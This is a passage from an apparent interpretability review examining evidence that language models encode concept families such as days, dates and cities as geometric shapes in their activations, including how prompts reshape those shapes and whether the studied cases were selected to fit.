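The scores of different shapes were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. They suggest that a model may have several valid shapes at once. The linear map makes this likely. Numbers in GPT-J lie on a curve with straight and circular parts, so one map could extract a line and another a circle. If every date had its own direction, a map could arrange the dates in almost any shape, and new sentences about the same dates would fit that shape too. A low stress therefore shows that a shape can be read from the activations, but not that the activations themselves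 have that shape.

They gave three models prompts about cities around the world and found that a closed surface, the sphere, fitted better than the alternatives, including a cylinder. The sphere scored 2.14 to 2.29 and the runner-up 1.98 to 2.12 on the negative logarithm of stress, where higher is better. This is some evidence for a globe rather than a flat map, and a globe avoids the jump in longitude at the 180° meridian. But the result has the same limitation as the sphere of stars, because cities could cluster by region and still give a good fit.

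Another result shows how the list of candidate shapes limits the answer. Some prompts contained both a starting date and a duration, and the recovered shape was a flat sheet with one axis for each. Dates are cyclic and durations aren't, so the natural shape would be a tube. But the line was the only candidate that could handle two quantities, so a tube could not have been selected.

To test whether the models use these shapes, the researchers added noise to the map's directions at the first layer. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell even when the noise affected only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The information about dates is therefore concentrated in the map's directions. But the test doesn't show that the dates form a circle there, because noise would do the same damage if they formed clusters.

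### Changing the shape with a sentence

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, changed the shape of a family more drastically. They told models that the calendar had been redefined and gave the days in a scrambled order, such as Wednesday, Monday and so on, that wrapped around at the end. For each day, they took the last-token activations three quarters of the way through the network and averaged them over many prompts. They then measured how well distances between the averages matched distances around each order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

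In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the match was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the normal one. Months and the hours on a clock gave similar results. The scrambled order appeared even when the prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story about it. The activations followed the normal order at the token for the day and switched to the scrambled order only towards the end of the sentence. The effect was weak or absent in smaller models. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters kept the normal ring, and Llama 3.1 8B did not form the scrambled one.

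David and Fomin also told the models that the seven days form a hierarchy, with one day as the parent of two others and so on. The days then separated by level, and persistent homology no longer showed the loop it had shown for the scrambled week. They describe this as a change of topology from a cycle to a tree. The evidence for a tree is limited because seven days fill only three levels, and three groups in a row could also match those levels. They say they do not claim a faithful tree.

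To test whether the models use the new order, David and Fomin replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another. The Gemma model then always gave the day after the replacement, following the scrambled order if the prompt contained one and the normal order if it didn't. This rules out a fixed table of which day follows which. But a model that found the day in the prompt's list and copied the next item would give the same answers without a ring. They acknowledge that their test shows where the day's identity matters, but not that the ring carries it.

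These results are a problem for the additive model, in which a family contributes the same shape whatever else is active. Sarfati's curves for the mean and standard deviation had already failed to combine additively, and the sphere of stars nearly vanished when the prompt wasn't about what is nearby in the sky.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) ran something close to a direct test in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and five others, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of [word]". When the prompt changed, each word's representation moved in its own direction and by its own amount, whereas in the simplest additive model, changing the prompt adds the same vector to every word.

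The movements were still related, though. Hu and colleagues' measure of spread implies that a word's direction typically differed from the average by 38 to 50 degrees, while unrelated directions would differ by about 90. A sum is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but it leaves out a lot. Some of what it leaves out may still be additive, because a prompt about sensory properties could activate "sour" for a lemon and "loud" for a drum.

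If context reshapes the families, the dimension count changes, but the conclusion about a single surface hardly changes, because a network whose families change shape with context has, if anything, more ways to vary than one that adds fixed shapes together.

### Were the cases chosen to fit?

Most of the concept families researchers have studied have an obvious shape in the world. Bhalla and colleagues tested nine on Llama 3.1 8B. They describe temperature, age, formality, sentence length and political bias as lines or one-dimensional ranges, days as a circle, years as a helix, colours as a paraboloid and places as a tree. None is a closed surface. We can't use a list made up mostly of concepts with obvious shapes to estimate what share of a model's concepts form curves.

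The choice of prompts also matters. Suppose every prompt has the form "They are 40 years old" and only the number changes. If the activations depend smoothly on that number, the main principal components will almost inevitably show a smooth curve, because little else varies between the prompts. In ordinary text, age is one of many things that vary, and the same curve may be a minor part of the activation.

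Unsupervised searches answer part of this objection. The weekday ring and the group for scientific imprecision both came from searches without labels, so manifolds are not just a product of the labels. Both searches favour groups that look like low-dimensional shapes, though, so they show that such shapes exist but not how common they are. Robinson's tests of token embeddings didn't select concept families, and the estimated dimension varied widely across the vocabulary.

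Causal tests address a different doubt, which is whether a curve matters to the model's behavior or is only a pleasing plot. Replacing six dimensions of the character-count curve changes where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks the line, which is good evidence that the curve's shape matters to that task. Such tests can't make up for selection, because researchers run them on the families that already looked like manifolds.

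A better estimate would start from a random sample of several hundred groups of dictionary vectors, or of several hundred nouns and adjectives from a dictionary. Before looking at the data, the researcher would decide what counts as a curve, a surface, a set of clusters or none of these. She would then report every result, including the failures, and repeat the analysis with ordinary sentences instead of templates.
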